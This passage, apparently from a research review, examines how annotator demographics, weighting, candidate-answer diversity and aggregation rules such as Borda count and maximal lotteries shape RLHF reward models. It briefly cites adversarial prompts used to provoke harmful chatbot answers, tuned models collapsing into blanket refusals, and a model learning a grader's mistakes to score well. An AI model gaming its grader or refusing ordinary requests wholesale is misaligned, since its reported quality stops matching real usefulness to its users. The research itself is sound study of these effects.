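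The HUMAINE paper suggests that the hierarchical structure absorbs some of the patterns found at intersections of demographic groups. It's hard to see how, because pulling the adjustments towards zero still leaves a sum of three separate effects. HUMAINE's rankings therefore don't account for intersections.

It is less clear how much this matters. Tie rates measure how decisive people are, and two groups can be equally decisive while preferring different models. The estimates are also noisy. Black supporters of Reform UK contributed only 26 observations. If their true tie rate is 10 percent, the observed rate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The largest UK deviation from the additive prediction was 8.5 points. In the US, the smallest cells had about 170 observations, which gives a typical error of about 2.3 points, and the largest deviation was 2.0. Much of the apparent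 effect of combinations could therefore be chance.

The researchers left out combinations of demographic traits partly because the groups would have contained too few people. When they crossed age, ethnicity and politics, the median group had 105 observations, and 47 percent had fewer than 100.

Smaller studies run out much sooner. Three age groups, four ethnicities and three parties make 36 cells, so 300 participants average about eight per cell. If 70 percent of the people in a cell's population prefer the blunt answer, the standard error of the share among eight of them is

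√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 8) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points

To reduce this to 5 points, a study would need 84 people per cell, or about 3,000 in total, assuming they are spread evenly across cells, which they usually aren't. If 6 percent of the 300 are Asian, those 18 people are split among nine cells, an average of two per cell.

Commercial samples can also match the population quite well overall and still contain hardly anyone from a given combination of age, ethnicity and sex. Prolific crosses five age brackets, five ethnicities and two sexes into 50 subgroups for its standard samples, and its British regional samples have 120 subgroups. The smallest representative sample that Kirk and colleagues could order was 300 people, an average of six for each of the 50 standard subgroups.

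### Weighting

If a sample has too few people from some category, researchers can give those people more weight. Post-stratification does this with the formula

weight = population share ÷ sample share

Suppose a category makes up 12 percent of the population but only 6 percent of a sample of 300. Its 18 members each get a weight of 12 ÷ 6 = 2, and everyone else gets 88 ÷ 94, or about 0.94. The 18 now count as 36. If 12 of them prefer the blunt answer, the estimate for their category is still two thirds, the same as before weighting. Weighting doubles the influence of these 18 people on the overall result, including any quirks they have, but adds no information about members of the category who were not recruited.

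If the sample has nobody from a category, the weighting formula divides by zero. This can happen. According to Kirk and colleagues, 28 workers supplied more than 80 percent of the feedback Anthropic described in 2022, and none of them was 55 or older.

HUMAINE applies census weights separately to its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. Its overall ranking can therefore correct for having too many young participants and too many Asian participants. But if combinations of age and ethnicity matter, it can't correct for having the wrong mix of ages among Asian participants.

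Weights can also go directly into training. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated this using tweets that real annotators had labelled as offensive or not. They invented two equally common types of people, one more likely than average to find a tweet offensive and the other less likely. In a skewed pool, each tweet had three annotators of the sensitive type and six of the other. The formula gives the sensitive type a weight of 1.5 and the other type 0.75. Only the 2:1 ratio matters, so the researchers used each judgment from the sensitive type twice.

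A classifier trained on the copied data estimated what share of people would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. A classifier trained without the copies gave worse estimates as the two types differed more. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that could have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method helped only on tweets where opinion was closely divided.

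For a reward model, the equivalent would be to multiply the loss on each comparison by the annotator's weight. That requires knowing the demographic category of whoever made each comparison.

The simulation is a best case for weighting, because type was the only systematic difference between the invented annotators. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen categories are related to the judgments. It also doesn't correct for differences between the people in a category who sign up and those who don't. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared a Prolific sample from 2024 with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated and more liberal, and had more experience with AI. Weighting by age and sex would have changed almost nothing, because the sample's age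 and sex shares were already about right.

### The case for coarse categories

Annotators can be described in more detail, but this takes time. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026), 30 crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts and named the parts of their identity that seemed relevant each time. They often named several at once, and the relevant ones changed from text to text. Participants spent 32 minutes on average on a task with only two rounds of judging, whereas choosing an age bracket from a menu takes a few seconds.

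There is also no census of which parts of their identity people consider relevant to a given text, so nobody can calculate population shares for them. Those shares are available for coarse categories such as age, which make it possible to compare very different datasets. Age brackets were enough to show that the people who provided most of Anthropic's 2022 feedback were all under 55, which a developer who rejected age groups as too crude could have missed. A category can show that a whole group is missing even if it predicts individual taste poorly.

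Coarse labels also protect annotators' privacy. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three annotators per country. It withholds their sensitive characteristics because the panels were so small, and it does not try to attribute disagreements to demographics. Even in PRISM, more than 20 countries of birth have only one participant each. A colleague might recognise such a person from their country of birth, age, religion and occupation, whereas "born in Africa, aged 25 to 34" fits many people.

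## What annotators are given to choose between

Balanced recruitment and weighting change whose choices count, but not which answers annotators can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the chatbot to mention the support of their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If every answer is secular, a devout annotator still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for, say, the shorter one.

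The Bradley-Terry formula shows why recruiting more devout annotators would not help. Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two qualities, brevity and faith, and training has to find their weights a and b:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (brevity of A − brevity of B) + b × (faith in A − faith in B)

If neither answer mentions faith, the last term is zero whatever b is, so the choices are equally consistent with a reward model that scores religious answers high and one that scores them low. Recruiting more devout annotators or giving their choices more weight would not determine b. A real reward model would still score religious answers, but those scores would come from its earlier training or from comparisons on other subjects.

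### A survey of people and models

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to find out whether models leave out answers that many people want. The polling company YouGov matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

The researchers used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as diversity, environmental protection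 and a say in decisions.

The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or tips for public speaking. For each prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote several answers that varied along one value dimension. The researchers hand-picked one answer from each end of that dimension and one "balanced" answer, then added the model's default answer as a fourth option. About 70 percent of the prompts used one of the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

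The traditional answer to "Who were the Normans?" was that they were "a mighty and noble people", and the secular-rational answer was that they were "medieval social actors" building "a network of power relations". The default answer, which the researchers also labelled secular-rational, was that the Normans were of Viking origin, settled in Normandy and conquered England in 1066.

Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked one answer to each. A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and the average was the person's position on that dimension. The researchers scored the other dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1 and survival as 0. In all five countries most people were near the middle, but many were well towards one pole or another. The results were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts weren't political, so on these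 questions a person's nationality was a poor guide to the values they preferred in an answer.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it 1 if it was more secular-rational, 0 if it was more traditional and 0.5 for a tie. It scored self-expression against survival in the same way. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41 percent of the human scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

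American participants chose Llama's default answer 61 percent of the time. Even in India, where it was least popular, people chose it 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had picked at random, so it would be wrong to conclude that 59 percent of people dislike what the models write. The researchers left these choices out of the main analysis because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two answers out of four. When they put the choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people still leaned towards survival values, and traditional and secular-rational preferences remained balanced.

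The scoring also exaggerates the gap between people and models. A model whose answer is slightly more secular than the balanced one scores 1, while a person who would prefer that answer may pick the balanced one as the closest option and score 0.5.

The human scores are also noisier because they average fewer prompts. Participants saw about seven prompts per dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common, and Americans had fewer than three left after the researchers removed the default choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.25 from the middle of the scale. A model's score averages about 21 prompts, so the same error would be about 0.09. This difference in noise would make people look more varied than models even if they weren't.

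### How alike the models' answers are

Other researchers have measured how similar models' answers are without reference to values. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2.

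Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated prompts are a weak comparison, because two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief are different ideas, but pairs of answers that differed in this way had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Models still often repeated the same idea, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river.

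Neither team had a sample of human answers for comparison, and people might also give familiar answers, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. The Meta survey has the same gap because its participants chose answers but did not write any. A person asked about the Normans might also mention only Vikings and 1066. This gap matters less for preference data than it might seem, because annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown, even if few other people would have written it.

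Preference training may itself make answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that were already likely to come from an untuned model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on those choices makes typical answers more common, and if the tuned model then writes the next set of candidates, annotators presumably have even less variety to choose from. But in the paper's own experiments, which used supervised tuning, some models started out too varied and tuning brought them closer to the target.

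### Two ways to generate a candidate set

Developers usually generate candidate sets by temperature sampling. A language model computes a score for every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all words

T is the temperature. Suppose only two words are possible, "time" with a score of 2 and "faith" with a score of 0. The model picks "faith" 2 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12 percent at 1 and 27 percent at 2. It draws a word at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The developer runs this procedure four times independently to get four candidates.

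A higher temperature makes word choice more random, but differently worded answers can still express the same values. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the answers. At a temperature of 1, averaged across the models, only 15 percent of sets of four answers included one expressing traditional values, and 30 percent included one expressing survival values.

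If each answer independently has a probability p of being traditional, the probability that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A coverage of 15 percent corresponds to a p of about 4 percent. Reaching 60 percent by drawing more answers would take about 23 per prompt, which is more than any annotator will read, and the number would be higher if some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional answer.

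Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. They did this with a single request: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the answers in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. It cannot do this when each answer comes from a separate run.

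Coverage of traditional values rose to 60 percent and of survival values to 53 percent, although the request included neither. For example, when GPT-4o separately wrote four answers to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

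### Training on both kinds

To test whether this affects what a model can learn, the researchers used opening prompts from PRISM, which recruited its participants for diversity, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They made three versions of the dataset. The first had answers that a single Llama model wrote separately, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had answers that a single Llama model wrote together.

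No human annotators chose between these answers. GPT-4o picked whichever one best expressed a target value, and the researchers repeated this for each of the four poles. They then tried to move two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, towards each pole by four methods:

- Prompting showed the model ten example prompts with their chosen answers.
- Supervised tuning trained it to reproduce the chosen answers.
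- DPO, applied after supervised tuning, trained it on the chosen and rejected answers.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also applied after supervised tuning, had the model write four new answers to each prompt. GPT-4o scored them against answers in the dataset, and training made the better ones more probable.

The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answer to be closer to the target value than the original model's answer, so 50 percent means no change. These are the results for DPO on the larger model:

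| Target value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The other methods mostly followed the same pattern. For traditional values on the larger model, the answers written together gave win rates of 58.5 percent with prompting, 70.8 with supervised tuning and 79.4 with GRPO. The best results from separately written answers were 51.6, 54.1 and 61.6. The answers written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where the win rate was 42.8 percent, below even the original model.

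Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that standard methods fail to learn these values from separately written answers, since DPO moved the smaller model to a win rate of 67.6 percent for self-expression. The GRPO comparison is also harder to interpret than the DPO one. With separately written answers, some models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a heavier penalty there to keep the model near its starting point. The heavier penalty alone could lower the win rate.

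Using 21 models instead of one helped surprisingly little, possibly because different companies' models offer annotators answers that differ more in house style than in values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on stylistic signs of which model had written an answer.

The win rates have limited meaning because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, and its judgments were imperfect. They matched the researchers' labels on about 86 percent of 120 PRISM comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78 percent for the survival one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a consistent but imperfect judge is good enough for testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences at all. But a model can also learn the judge's mistakes and score well for them. After seeing examples of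 secular-rational answers that had been written together, the smaller Llama began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. GPT-4o may have rewarded such labels even where the advice had hardly changed.

The targets were also the extremes of each dimension, and few people want a chatbot that is as traditional as possible about everything. Someone may want an answer about grief to draw on faith but still want a plain account of the Normans. The experiment gives good evidence that training can't pick up a preference when the candidate answers don't vary in the relevant way, but weaker evidence that answers written together would help a model learn what Brazilian Catholics or older Italians want. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result comparatively weak because they tested only these two broad dimensions.

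### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66 percent are not in English. A data-labelling platform hired the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions, so they were not following a rulebook.

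Each conversation lasted two to four turns. On each turn, an annotator chose among four answers and then wrote the next message. On the first turn, Llama had written three of the answers together, and the fourth was its default answer. On later turns, it wrote all four together. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons.

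Recruitment was still difficult, even with better candidate responses. In India, 69 percent of the annotators were men and only about 4 percent were 55 or over. Older people often needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment to reach underrepresented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education.

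The ready-made prompts also have a gap in subject matter, because the researchers told Llama to avoid emotional health, physical health, politics and civil rights, among other subjects, when it drafted them. The grieving user's message would probably have been left out. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, family or politics, but few of those prompts would have been judged by several people.

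All the answers also came from one Llama model, so the only religious answers annotators could choose were Llama's versions of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from people's stated values. It turns responses to a values survey covering 92 countries into synthetic preference data, with realistic scenarios built around those values. This ensures that the values appear in the data, but the text is still generated by a model, and people's survey answers about religion or family may not predict which chatbot answer they would choose. In the Meta survey, the two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had used to distinguish countries hardly distinguished them on everyday prompts.

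## How pooling turns disagreement into one reward

For a single pair of answers, it is easy to work out what a reward model learns from everyone's choices together.

### Shares of labels act as votes

Let P be the share of all choices on the pair that favour answer A, and let d be the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −P × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − P) × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

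Its slope with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − P, so the loss is smallest when sigmoid(d) equals P. If group g supplies a share w_g of the choices and picks A at a rate p_g, then P is the sum of w_g × p_g over the groups, and

d = logit(sum of w_g × p_g), where logit(x) = log(x ÷ (1 − x))

Suppose group 1 supplies 70 percent of the labels and picks A 60 percent of the time, while group 2 supplies 30 percent and picks A 20 percent of the time. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48 percent, and the gap is −0.08. The table shows the results for other shares of labels from the same two groups. For the last column, the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty weight β is 0.1.

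| Group 1's share of labels | Pooled rate for A | Score gap | How often the tuned model answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 70% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 80% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |

Each person holds the same opinion in every row, but recruiting a few more people from group 1 is enough to change which answer the model usually gives. The last column shows that tuning can exaggerate a narrow majority. With a β of 1, the model would answer A exactly as often as the annotators chose it, and a smaller β pushes it further towards the majority's answer.

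Each label counts as one vote, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges 100. The 28 workers who supplied more than 80 percent of Anthropic's 2022 feedback had over four times as much influence as all the other workers combined.

### What one judgment per person leaves out

People in one category can be firmly split, like the tenants and landlords in the rent example, and still produce the same average as people who are all unsure. If researchers ask each person only once, they can't distinguish a category in which everyone would pick A 60 percent of the time from one in which 60 percent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

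Asking each person twice would reveal the difference, because 48 percent of people in the unsure category would pick A once and B once, while nobody in the divided category would. The researchers would need an identifier for each annotator, because without one they would only see that 60 percent of all choices were A. People may remember their first choice, so the second question would have to use a different pair with a similar contrast, such as another blunt answer and another cautious one.

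*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of annotator exist and how common each is. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. OpenAI could link the choices used to train InstructGPT to individual contractors, so it could have looked for consistent individual tastes even without knowing anyone's age or nationality.

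### More than two answers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything, such as an annotator's identity, that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that an annotator picks it over another answer.

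Halpern and colleagues prove that an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The loss is smallest when, for every answer, the average win rate implied by the scores equals the average win rate in the data, and raising an answer's score raises its implied win rate against every opponent.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

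| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| Blue | 3 of 5 | – | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Green | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – | 20% |

Three people out of five rank blue first, so it beats each of the other colours, but red has the highest average. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put red about 0.31 above blue, which implies that people prefer red to blue 58 percent of the time, while the true figure is 40 percent.

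If green had not been an option, blue would have won, even though everyone prefers red to green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated choices. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were two. The set of candidate answers can therefore decide which one wins, even when annotators' opinions of the leading answers stay the same. If most candidates are near-copies of one cautious answer, an answer's score mostly reflects how often annotators prefer it to that one.

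Whether red is the wrong result is debatable, since nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and they note the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results. That amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, and it would choose blue here.

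The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red's average would fall to 40 percent and blue would win. Paid annotators probably know too little about the other answers and annotators to do this, but the risk is more realistic on public voting sites.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be adjusted independently. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters and can do worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A.

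### Strength of preference

Comparisons also contain little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20 percent better off by ten units each. The average user gains 1.2 units, but a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would score a response that mentions the grant 1.39 points lower than one that doesn't, because logit(0.2) is −1.39. If 80 percent of users are well-off, a representative pool of annotators would produce the same result.

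Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and picks A over B with probability

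sigmoid(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

where k measures how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. With one comparison per person, and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) ÷ (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 when k is 1 and 2.53 when k is 5. More consistent people lead to larger losses because their choices contain less information about how strong their preferences are. When people are inconsistent, those with a mild preference pick the answer they like less more often than those with a strong preference do, whereas perfectly consistent people make the same choices however much they care.

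A population similar to the one in their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k is 5 and a fifth of users have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer. The other four fifths have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for every other answer. The first group picks A 99 percent of the time and the second picks it 38 percent of the time, so A and every other answer each win almost exactly half of their comparisons. It is therefore impossible to tell from the comparisons that A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

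RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 when k is 5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with k. This can happen if annotators mostly compare two answers with a third that the tuned model is almost never allowed to give. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well but may rank the first two answers in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad the worst case is when the candidates come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice. All these figures are for populations constructed to make a method fail, so they are weak evidence of how much real users lose.

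### Ten reasons for disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at why real annotators disagree. They obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only combined labels. Four people had judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

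The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
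| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). The two answers were based on different but reasonable readings of the prompt. One described the software in the first person, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input.

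Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to factors such as unclear prompts and response style. They did not analyse the annotators' demographics, so it is possible that older people, for example, prefer longer answers. But much of the disagreement would probably remain within any demographic group, because two people of the same age can easily read the PostgreSQL prompt differently, and the same person may want a long answer about regional styles of hot pot and a short one about which necklace to buy.

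The researchers also tested whether reward models can tell divided pairs apart from high-agreement pairs, where nobody opposed the majority's choice. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset and measured the probability that the higher-scoring answer wins. For models trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this averaged 79 percent on high-agreement pairs and 80 percent on divided ones. Training on every individual label lowered the averages to 67 and 66 percent, still one point apart. On HelpSteer2, the models were three or four percentage points less confident about divided pairs.

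The formula for a single pair implies that a reward model trained on every label should give an evenly split pair a score gap of zero. But the test pairs were new, so the models had to predict disagreement from the text alone, and they could not. When a smaller score gap is treated as a sign of disagreement, the models ranked a random divided pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair only 44 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

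An AI judge did not separate the two kinds of pair on MultiPref either. It declared a winner for 74 percent of divided pairs and 73 percent of high-agreement ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested an older reward model on 150 pairs and found a related weakness. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the estimated share of people preferring each answer when a prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when a prompt had several.

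A reward model can instead estimate a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own versions identified divided pairs 58 to 65 percent of the time on the same measure, which is an improvement but still far from reliable. They predicted individual choices about as well as ordinary reward models.

Even a rough estimate of disagreement can be useful, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found with Anthropic's 2022 data. Annotators had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both kinds has no information about which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer by the pessimistic end of its estimated range reduced this to 13 percent, with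 only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Maximal lotteries

The voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend in place of the Borda count chooses probabilities for the answers instead of scores. Let M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for any other set of probabilities q,

sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) ≥ 0

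So on average, people prefer the lottery's answer to any rival method's at least half the time. In the colour example, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is an option. If three people's rankings form a circle, with majorities preferring red to blue, blue to green and green to red, it picks each colour a third of the time. When the researchers trained Gemma on such a circle with a method that approximates the lottery, Gemma gave each colour about a third of the time. With standard RLHF, it settled on green, although the rankings didn't favour green over the other colours.

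This kind of training is called Nash learning from human feedback. Gölz and colleagues proved that, with or without the penalty, it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.

But lotteries do not protect minorities. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always selects it, even when the majority is narrow. In the two-group example, it would never select A, because the pooled rate for A is 48 percent.

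The lottery can also be very sensitive to recruitment. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented example of three language models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a circle, since they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each majority is 80 to 20. The lottery always chooses model 1 if 51 percent of the pool speaks English, but chooses models 1 and 3 about half the time each if 49 percent does.

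Khalaf and colleagues grouped real votes from the public site Arena by the language of the prompt and found that the groups' preferences differed. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random had opposite majorities 42 to 47 percent of the time. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version that maximizes the win rate in the worst-served language group spread its choices over four models and left the best-served groups somewhat worse off.

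Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained a single lottery over the coffees for everyone, and checked the results against the ratings for six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The lottery raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several of the groups. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, compared with 1.12 when people received a coffee at random. Letting the probabilities depend on a person's groups reduced it to 1.08. The theoretical guarantee for this approach weakens as favourites within a group diverge. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among chatbot answers.

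### The case for pooling

A company with millions of users needs a default answer for people it knows nothing about, and any way of choosing one favours some preferences over others. Pooling at least uses all the data. If group 2 in the first example had its own reward model, that model would learn from only 30 percent of the labels, and the random error in an estimated rate would be about 1.8 times as large as with all of them.

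Averaging also cancels out mistakes. If annotators share a preference but each picks the better answer only 70 percent of the time, a majority of five picks it 84 percent of the time. Most pairs get only one judgment, but a reward model can get a similar benefit by learning from many comparable pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers correctly by average utility under one main condition, which is that people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer and independently from one answer to the next. This condition reasonably describes careless clicks but not the Pell Grant example, because users differ enormously in how much they value an answer that mentions the grant. But they also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because it would favour whoever holds the most extreme views.

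Pooling is easiest to justify for disagreements about style, because a user who finds the default answer too long can ask for a shorter one. It is much harder to justify when the default answer leaves out something a minority needs since, for example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant is unlikely to ask about it.

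## How much people in the same category disagree

Giving each demographic category its own reward would solve the problems of pooling only if people in the same category mostly wanted the same answers. Some researchers test whether they do by separating the variation in judgments between categories from the variation within them. Others compare agreement within a category to agreement across categories, or check whether knowing someone's categories helps predict their judgments.

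Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example of a large difference between groups. A user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and a chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 American annotators, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Seventy percent of the 23 Black annotators called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White annotators.

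For a yes-or-no judgment, let p be the overall share of annotators who say "unsafe", p_g the share in group g, and w_g that group's share of the annotators. The variance then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = sum of w_g × p_g(1 − p_g) + sum of w_g × (p_g − p)²

The first sum is the variation within groups and the second is the variation between them. For the Black and White annotators here, the between-group part is only 11 percent of the total. Two White annotators drawn at random disagree 48 percent of the time, two Black annotators 44 percent, and a White and a Black annotator 55 percent. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a racial difference, so the difference is presumably smaller in most others. If two groups of equal size say "unsafe" 60 and 40 percent of the time, the between-group part is 4 percent of the total.

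### Agreement inside groups and across them

The lynching conversation comes from DICES-350, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built for comparisons of this kind (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and dropped 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria, whereas most annotation projects have only three to five people judge each item.

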